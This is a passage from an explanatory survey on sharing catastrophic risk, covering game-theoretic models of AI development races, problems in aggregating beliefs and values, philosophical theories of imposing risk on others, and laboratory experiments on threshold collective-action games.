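Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

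| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when neglecting safety will help them. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can be safe when it is far ahead but must take risks to stay in front when a rival is close. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low.

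One exception is that adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that cuts corners is unlikely to beat many rivals. Another is that teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when both capability and enmity matter little.

### What later race models change

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead watch each other and stop at any time. Further development brings more profit but also more danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when it is high enough, each would stop if the other did, so the firms face a coordination problem.

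If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, neither ever goes beyond the point where it would stop even if it knew the other had already stopped. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs. Learning of a stop sooner does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

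In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can pause and then resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms start level with safety research, they would be better off keeping pace with it than racing when racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year. But they might still race. The paper mainly studies outcomes in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, restraint is stable but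 racing is not.

"Low" here means low relative to the firms' profits. A firm that counts only its own losses may race at a level of danger the public would never accept. If both firms race forever, a disaster is certain eventually, even if the risk in any one year is small.

These models show that the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy. In a single race, learning that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. Over a longer period, firms need information to check that their rivals are holding back, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race and more when they learn they are close.

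In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure the separate incentives that the prize and the danger create. Each laboratory improves its chance at the prize by going faster, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory would hurt them all. In Gan's example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory slowed down, its rivals would slow down only partially, so the benefit would be much smaller.

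Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to laboratories ignoring the danger they impose on each other. These figures are illustrations of the mechanism, not predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for only 44% of the difference.

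Competition may lead firms to move too quickly or to wait too long. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may also delay too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments.

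In some models, one rival is ahead of the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that if the rivalry is moderate, the state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can share other discoveries with a state that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and this pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

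Finally, an article in Lawfare disputes that there is a race to win. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances, so being first may bring little lasting benefit. Developers who believed this would have less reason to sacrifice safety. But a belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage can start a race just as easily if it is false.

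### Combining different beliefs and values

A group that has prevented both lone action and racing still has to agree on how much risk to accept. A natural method is to combine its members' estimates of how likely harm is, separately combine their views of how bad it would be, and then calculate whether the technology is worth the risk. This method can lead the group to reject a technology that every member wants.

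Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 20. One group of people thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Another thinks it has a 50% chance of causing a loss of only 20, because they care less about the same harm. Both expect to gain 10:

20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

20 − 0.50 × 20 = 10.

If a regulator averages their beliefs and values, the chance of the harm is 25.5% and the loss is 510. The expected result is

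20 − 0.255 × 510 = −110.

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that other ways of combining the two cannot avoid this kind of conflict in general. Their result concerns a group that tries to choose as a rational person would, by weighing values by probabilities. In outline, no rule can always meet all four of these conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values.
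- If all the members agree on a probability, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses one option when every member prefers another.
- No single member's beliefs always determine the group's.

A regulator could satisfy everyone's preferences by averaging the two expected gains of 10 instead of averaging beliefs and values separately. But the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin questioned whether such preferences deserve so much respect. He called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" because people reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. In the example, the first group would oppose the technology if it learned that the chance of harm was above 2%, while the second would support it unless harm was certain. Better evidence could therefore end the agreement, and a regulator that approves the technology before then may be taking advantage of a mistake by the first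 group.

When a group overrides unanimous support on the basis of average figures, it makes a decision that none of its members would make, using figures that none of them believes. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed as a compromise that a group should have to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average beliefs and values separately without contradiction, because it may overrule its members when they agree for conflicting reasons.

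The difficulty also arises in ordinary regulation. HSE prefers to leave risk estimates to specialists and the weighing of benefits to Parliament and the public. This makes sense if specialists know more about accidents and citizens should choose the values. But it separates beliefs from values, so it can produce a limit that differs from the one every citizen would have chosen.

### When altruism and agreement help

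Altruism alone does not prevent the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even when everyone involved wants what is best for all. It also does not resolve the conflict over combining beliefs and values, since altruists can disagree about both. It can stop a race, but only if nobody minds who wins. In the 2013 model, full safety for every team is then a stable outcome that gives everyone the highest possible payoff. Altruists who think a rival would misuse the technology could still race to prevent that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

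If everyone makes the same estimate of a release's value, no one is more optimistic than the rest, so the unilateralist's curse disappears, though they may all be wrong. If everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, a group can add up its members' expected gains and losses without the conflict that Hylland and Zeckhauser identified. But competitors who agree completely about the danger can still race, because each gains by being first.

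| Problem | Everyone is altruistic | Everyone shares the same beliefs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | Continues | Disappears | Disappears |
| Race | Continues if people disagree about who should win | Continues | Disappears |
| Conflict between combining beliefs and values | Continues | Disappears | Disappears |

The last column assumes that altruists also agree about what is good for everyone. But altruists who share every factual belief could still disagree about how much good extra wealth does, as in Jones's model. If either of two such altruists could launch the technology alone, the more permissive one would set the limit on risk for both.

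## Moral arguments about imposing risk on others

Two people can agree on how likely a technology is to kill and how much good it would do, yet disagree about whether anyone may use it, because they disagree about what people owe to those they put in danger. An invented case helps to compare philosophers' answers. Suppose a technology would give everyone alive ten more years of healthy life, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone the moment someone switches it on. If people have 40 years left on average, or 50 with the technology, the danger lowers each person's life expectancy by about 18 days, and the benefit is 200 times as large.

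### The problem of paralysis

Most people believe they have a right not to be killed, even to benefit many others. Extending this to an absolute right not to face risks without consent seems natural, but it would forbid many ordinary activities. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die in an accident, every flight carries some danger to people on the ground, and smoke from a coal fire harms the neighbours' health. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in a survey of the debate, call this the "problem of paralysis", because almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. But if nobody had any right against risk, people could impose any gamble with a good average result, even if others bore all the danger.

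One solution is to apply the right only above a certain probability of harm. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that this fits badly with the view, usual among defenders of rights, that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they recognise no minimum harm, they have no obvious reason to recognise a minimum probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, replies that a small chance of a large harm need not count the same as a small but certain harm. But he agrees that a theory of rights offers no way to work out the limit, so it would have to be set on other grounds.

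*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to keep a right against risk from forbidding nearly all ordinary activity. One is to limit the right, and the other is to let people infringe it if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can explain where the limit lies.

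Compensation cannot address the risk that a new technology kills everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. This principle would forbid such a technology, but taken strictly, it would also forbid driving, since nobody can repair a death in a road accident.

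### Expected benefit

Conventional risk analysis avoids paralysis by allowing people to impose a risk if, as Hansson states the rule, the total benefits outweigh the total harms, weighted by their probabilities. If only people now alive count, the invented technology passes easily. It would pass at any risk below 20%, since an 80% chance of living 50 years is worth the same, on average, as 40 years for certain.

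The rule is easiest to defend for decisions with many independent results. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance variations largely cancel out. They can't cancel out when a single failure kills everyone. Hansson gives nuclear war as an example of a disaster too large for any number of other decisions to offset. It may still be reasonable to follow the average in such a case, but the usual reason for doing so doesn't apply.

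An average risk doesn't show who bears it. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Sending the repairman results in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas results in 10, so a rule of minimizing expected deaths requires the manager to send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. This objection is weak against a technology that gives everyone the same benefit and the same risk, but it would be stronger if a few owners kept most of the benefit.

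### Consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers can say no. Häggström contrasts the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the world's 8 billion people for permission to risk their lives.

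Giving everyone a veto would not work. Even if only one person in a million refused the invented technology, 8,000 people would block it. People could also block each other's cars and coal fires, and Hansson expects the result to be "a society of stalemates". Häggström concludes that informed consent, as doctors use the term, does not suit projects on this scale. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An election would make the decision more legitimate than a company could alone. But the losing side and people in other countries would still face a risk they had not agreed to.

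Some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it or how likely they were to end up in any given place. He thought they would choose the society whose worst position was best. John Harsanyi, who had studied the problem earlier, assumed that people had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average well-being.

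Their rules give opposite answers to the invented case, although neither was writing about gambles with extinction. People who looked only at the worst outcome would refuse the technology even if the risk were one in a trillion, while people who went by the average would accept it. Hansson points out that if everyone agrees only because they all follow the same decision rule, their agreement adds nothing to the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also doubtful that imagining ignorance of one's own place in society helps with real risks, which involve a different kind of uncertainty.

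### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then gradually refines his account of when other considerations override it. Allowing a risk only when it brings a greater benefit to the person exposed would rule out driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. But the pedestrian may also drive, and everyone may be better off if everyone is allowed to. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another, whose neighbours use the products of the first.

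A system of exchanges can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson describes a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore proposes that people may endanger someone only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The invented technology seems to meet this condition, since everyone gains ten years and runs the same risk. One doubt is that drivers endanger each other, whereas here a few people would endanger everyone else, who have no similar power over them. Another is that the technology, though better for everyone than doing without it, may not be better than waiting five years for a safer version. Hansson's condition also does not require consent. A woman who would rather keep her 40 years than gamble them for 50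 could still have to take part, if "her advantage" means what is good for her rather than what she wants. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary and accepts that it needs to be more specific.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, the theory that an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so one person's death outweighs any number of headaches. For risks, they must also decide whether to judge complaints before the event, when each person has only a chance of harm, or after it, when some people have suffered.

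Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging before the event. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example and then criticises his view. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there are three to choose from:

- The sure vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death.
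- The selective vaccine protects 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names are known in advance.

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For each child, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average, which is better than the 8 from the sure vaccine, so Frick would choose the risky one. If a child dies, the doctors can tell the family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the 1,000 named children, so he would reject the selective vaccine. Someone who judges after the event would choose the sure vaccine over both of the others. Some children are practically certain to die from the risky vaccine, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

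Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which has weaker glass. The villain will either shoot at the weaker box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring the people in them and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weaker box, contractualists must save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weaker box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then permits the killing, even though the only difference is that nobody can see who will die. Rüger argues that this is a disguised form of adding up harms and benefits across people, which contractualism was meant to avoid.

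*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging useful but risky practices by people's prospects before the event cannot explain why society owes the victims compensation. On this approach, if a risk was in everyone's interest when they took it, the victims seem to have nothing to complain about.

Judging risks after the event could forbid road traffic, because traffic is almost certain to kill someone, and that person's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging after the event, but the main task it leaves is to explain why this approach would not forbid many valuable activities. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they have to live with. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), Barbara Fried doubts that any such solution can succeed.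 She argues that rules for ordinary risks must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one, the kind of trade-off contractualists reject.

### When everyone dies together

A small change to the invented case separates the two kinds of contractualism. If the technology instead gives each person a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of death, each person's prospects stay the same, but it becomes practically certain that about 8 million people will die.

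| Test | Everyone dies or nobody does | About 8 million people die |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute right against risk | Forbidden without everyone's consent | Forbidden without everyone's consent |
| Expected benefit to people now alive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hansson's exchange of risks | Allowed if the system is fair | Allowed if the system is fair |
| Contractualism before the event | Allowed | Allowed |
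| Contractualism after the event | Allowed | Forbidden |

The last row depends on how contractualists count complaints when everyone's fate is linked. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran weights each complaint by the chance that the harm will happen. If the deaths are separate, someone will almost certainly lose 40 years, which is worse than missing out on ten. If everyone dies together, each of the 8 billion complaints counts for only a thousandth of its full strength, and contractualists may not add them up. They would therefore forbid a technology that kills 8 million people but allow one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than losing one person in a thousand will find this hard to accept.

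Curran's examples are about preventing risks, not imposing them, but they raise the same difficulty. In one, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives on average, but contractualists seem to have to choose Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept, but suggests that a government can justify a long programme of protection against natural disasters because, over many years, it can expect to save somebody. That defence does not work well for a danger that could strike only once and probably never will. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects the most popular forms of both views and argues that preventing a small risk to many people should sometimes come first.

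### People not yet born

Future people cannot consent to the risks that new technologies impose on them. Requiring consent from everyone a project might affect would therefore block any project with lasting effects, while requiring it only from living people would let them risk everything that later generations would inherit. A government could appoint trustees to represent future people, but the trustees would have to guess whether those people would be cautious and put the worst-off first, like Rawls's choosers, or would maximize average welfare, like Harsanyi's.

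Reciprocity is a separate difficulty because later generations can do nothing to or for people who are already dead, whereas drivers can endanger each other. A defender of Hansson's proposal might answer that each generation inherits benefits and dangers from the last and passes others on. This answer may work for pollution or nuclear waste, where the people harmed will exist and may also have inherited something useful.

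Under a moral theory based only on harm to particular people, risking extinction with a new technology does not harm future generations. If the technology causes extinction, there are no later generations, and if it succeeds, they inherit its benefits. Every future person therefore gains from the decision to use it, even though the gamble could prevent all of them from living.

Curran also mentions the non-identity problem as an obstacle. Major decisions affect who is born, so people with lives worth living cannot easily complain about a choice without which they would never have existed. She sets this problem aside, along with changes in population size, and assumes that future people can complain just as living people can. Even then, she finds their complaints usually weak, because most attempts to improve the far future change each person's prospects only slightly. If complaints may not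 be added together, the huge number of future people, which was decisive in Bostrom's 2013 calculation, makes no difference. Häggström sympathizes with arguments from future generations but now considers them an impractical detour in the debate about AI, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

### Why moral argument has not produced a number

Moral argument can show that some positions are inconsistent. People who drive cannot claim an absolute right against risk for themselves, and people who would not send a repairman to his death cannot rely on averages alone. Moral argument can also change what needs justifying. Hansson notes that under his proposal, whoever imposes a risk must give reasons for exposing each particular person, not just defend the risk in general.

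Setting a limit on probability requires assumptions or judgements beyond these moral theories. Contractualism applied before the event allows the hypothetical technology at any risk below 20%, as the expected-benefit rule does, but that figure comes from the assumed ten extra years rather than from the theory. Hansson's proposal requires a judgement about which shares are fair, and philosophers who accept the proposal could disagree about this. He reports that the most commonly suggested limits for a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, but he presents them as a record of what people accept, not what they ought to accept.

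The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter" and treats it as a matter of individual judgement. Häggström declines to give his own, but thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because if every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

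## Laboratory experiments on shared risks

Experimenters observe how people share a danger, while economists and philosophers work out how people would or should share it. In a typical experiment, volunteers receive money and lose most of it if their group fails to reach a shared target. The sums are small, but experimenters can change one rule at a time and see which changes make groups fail.

### Raising €120 to avoid a loss

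Many of these experiments use a game that Milinski and colleagues designed in 2008 to imitate the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes its rules. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. They cannot talk, but after each round they see what everyone gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they face a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing what they have left, depending on the version of the game. Either way, they do not get their contributions back. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the money from successful groups went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

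An equal share of the target is €20 per player.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each player keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |

In the 10% version, players who cared only about money did better by letting the group fail, so those failures don't show that people cannot cooperate. At 50%, players had nothing to gain on average by paying. Only the 90% version tests whether people can avoid a danger that is clearly worth avoiding, and five of its ten groups failed. Those five came close to the target, which is the worst way to fail, because the players had paid nearly their full share and then probably lost the rest.

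### Why a known threshold should help

Economists usually treat climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by polluting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all cut back. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) argues that a catastrophe at a known point changes the problem. Suppose that five players in the 90% game pay €20 each. The sixth can pay €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and keep €4 on average, so paying is better. But if nobody else pays, one player cannot raise €120, so paying is a waste. This is a coordination game, in which both outcomes are stable and the players only have to settle on the better one.

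A treaty could help them do so. Barrett calculates what would happen if one of the six refused to join. The other five could pay €84 between them and leave the outsider to pay the remaining €36 or face the 90% risk. Either way, the outsider could expect to end up with about €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty. Fear of the catastrophe is therefore enough to deter players from staying out, and the treaty needs no separate penalty.

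He therefore blames the failures in 2008 mainly on the ban on communication. Tavoni and colleagues tested the effect of communication in 2011, in a game with a 50% chance of loss. Hurlstone and colleagues report that non-binding pledges raised the share of successful groups from 50% to 70% when players started as equals, and from 20% to 60% when half of them started poorer. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could communicate, even in culturally mixed groups.

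In the 2011 experiment, half of the equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with 10% of groups facing the same risk in 2008. The difference may have arisen because a computer made everyone in the 2011 equal groups pay €2 in each of the first three rounds, which encouraged them to keep cooperating.

### Uncertain damage and an uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave when they do not know exactly what they face. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, enough for ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the group's ten players. If a group bought too few chips, each member lost money. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, which ensured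 that nobody lost money overall. Before buying, everyone proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

The simplest version had a threshold of 150 chips and a loss of €15 per player. In the second, the loss was uncertain and could be anywhere from €10 to €20. The third had threshold uncertainty, or not knowing at what point a shared danger turns into catastrophe. The threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel set it only after the players had bought their chips. The fourth version combined both kinds of uncertainty. Each version had ten groups.

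| Uncertain feature | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they were bound to suffer the loss. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

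The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth must also buy 15 for the group to reach it. Those chips cost €6 and pay back €0.75, so the player spends a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. The purchase would be worthwhile even if the loss were only €10, which is why uncertainty about the damage did not hinder cooperation.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma again, because the group should buy 200 chips but each member gains by leaving the expensive ones to others. If everyone had agreed to buy 20, a player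 who bought only the ten cheap chips would save €10 and lose only €2 on average.

If everyone buys only the cheap chips, the group has 100, and the loss is still certain. A purely selfish player would therefore buy none, so the theory predicts that nobody buys any. People did better than this, buying about eight chips each on average. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports that groups with no threshold bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups with an uncertain one. The prospect of catastrophe led people to buy more chips, but the average group still fell short of 100, the lowest possible threshold.

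Players' attitudes to risk did not explain any of these results. In every version of the 2012 game, about 60% of the players were risk-averse when the experimenters asked them about a separate gamble, and these players bought no more chips than the rest. So a group that runs into a danger may not have decided that the danger is acceptable. Its members may all want to avoid it but find that their own contributions make too little difference.

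### What pledges are worth

When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the simplest version, the two groups that failed each had one player who bought far fewer chips than promised. Even in a coordination game, a group can fail if one member in ten breaks a promise and the others haven't bought enough extra chips to make up the difference.

Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher group totals than those who did, but contributed about half as much. Only 18% kept their pledges. When asked to explain their pledges, 66% said they wanted to encourage others to contribute, whereas most players who knew the threshold said they wanted to signal what they would do or to build trust. Proposals also became tactical when the threshold was unknown. The best total for the group was 200, but only 29% of players proposed it, and many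 preferred a figure they thought others would find realistic. Most said afterwards that they felt little or no betrayal, which suggests that they had not taken each other's pledges at face value.

The groups facing an uncertain threshold would have seemed more cautious to anyone who read only the proposals and pledges.

### How precisely people must know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that it pays back. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, each chip within that range reduces the expected loss by €15/w. Buying is worthwhile when

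15/w ≥ 0.95, so w ≤ 15.8.

Cooperation should therefore be possible if the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, but not if it lies between 140 and 160.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

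The six other groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the next two versions was certain to suffer it. A difference of five chips at either end of the range produced this sharp change, which occurred where the theory predicted. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so they do not count as a replication. Success also fell from eight groups to four within the supposedly safe zone. Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant difference between those two versions, but with ten groups in each, their test could easily have missed one.

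### Warnings that arrive partway through

People usually learn about a danger gradually. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied whether a group that starts out uninformed can still succeed if it gets better information later. They recruited 240 people, mostly young adults, at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. Each player had $40 and contributed over ten rounds, as in the 2008 game, but could also make proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money.

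Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it to within 30% of $120 ($84 to $156) or within 10% ($108 to $132).

| Information | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $119 | 90% |
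| Uncertain throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Warning to within 30% | $109 | 38% |
| Warning to within 10% | $124 | 61% |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The evidence that it also helped groups avoid the loss is weaker, because the rise in the share of groups that did so, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues think it would have been significant with more groups.

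Groups also accepted risks they could have removed cheaply. After the precise warning, a total of $132, or $22 per player, would have removed the danger completely. Only two of the ten groups reached that amount. Most aimed for about $120, which saved each player $2 but left a 50% chance of disaster.

The 10% figure is not a general rule. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a range of 140 to 160 was still too wide, even though it was within 7% of its midpoint. By their formula, the precision people need depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of preventing it.

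Threshold uncertainty was also less harmful in the repeated game than in the single-round game, where the chance of avoiding the loss fell almost to zero. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Any contribution lowers the risk when the range starts at $0, whereas the first 100 chips did not reduce it in the game with a range of 100 to 200. But players in the repeated game also gave more, about 85% of the expected threshold compared with about half, and they could see over several rounds whether others were keeping their word. The result looks reliable, since Dannenberg and colleagues had earlier run the same two versions without warnings and found success rates of 100% and about 42%.

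A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested such warnings with 750 people in groups of five, each player starting with 40 tokens. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Contributions rose sharply after both warnings, enough to make groups more likely to reach the 100 tokens they had first expected to need. But the increase could be too small to reach the new threshold. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by half-time, about what the model predicts for cooperative players, needed another 90 to reach 150, and could contribute at most 100 in the second half. In total, warned groups gave about as much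 as groups that had known from the start only that the threshold was between 100 and 200.

One result from the same experiment conflicts with the earlier ones. When the expected threshold was 100 tokens, or half of the players' money, groups that were unsure of the threshold contributed as much as groups that knew it. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the expected threshold was 150 tokens, or three quarters of their money. The experiment had 25 groups in each version instead of ten, so this is better evidence than most of the earlier comparisons. It suggests that people can cope with an uncertain threshold when being cautious doesn't take too much of their money.

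### When some players have more to lose

Most of these games give every player the same wealth and the same risk. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013, described in Hurlstone et al. 2016) varied both. When every player had €40, 88% of groups reached the target. When two players had €80 and four had €20, 63% of groups succeeded if everyone faced the same chance of loss, 75% if the rich faced a higher chance, and only 13% if the poor did.

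The poor players could not have reached the target alone, because the standard game requires €120 and four players with €20 each can raise at most €80. A group can therefore run a risk that most of its members find unacceptable, because the members who could afford to prevent it are less exposed. But in a 2011 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, rich players made up for smaller contributions from poorer players when the group also had a target to reach by the halfway point. By contrast, *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

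### Decisions that one person can make alone

In the threshold games, disaster follows when too few people act. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, in which any one person can make a risky event happen for everyone. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played economic games. Everyone able to act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

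People often acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more, which is the error behind the unilateralist's curse. But they also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from acting even when acting seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often overall. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

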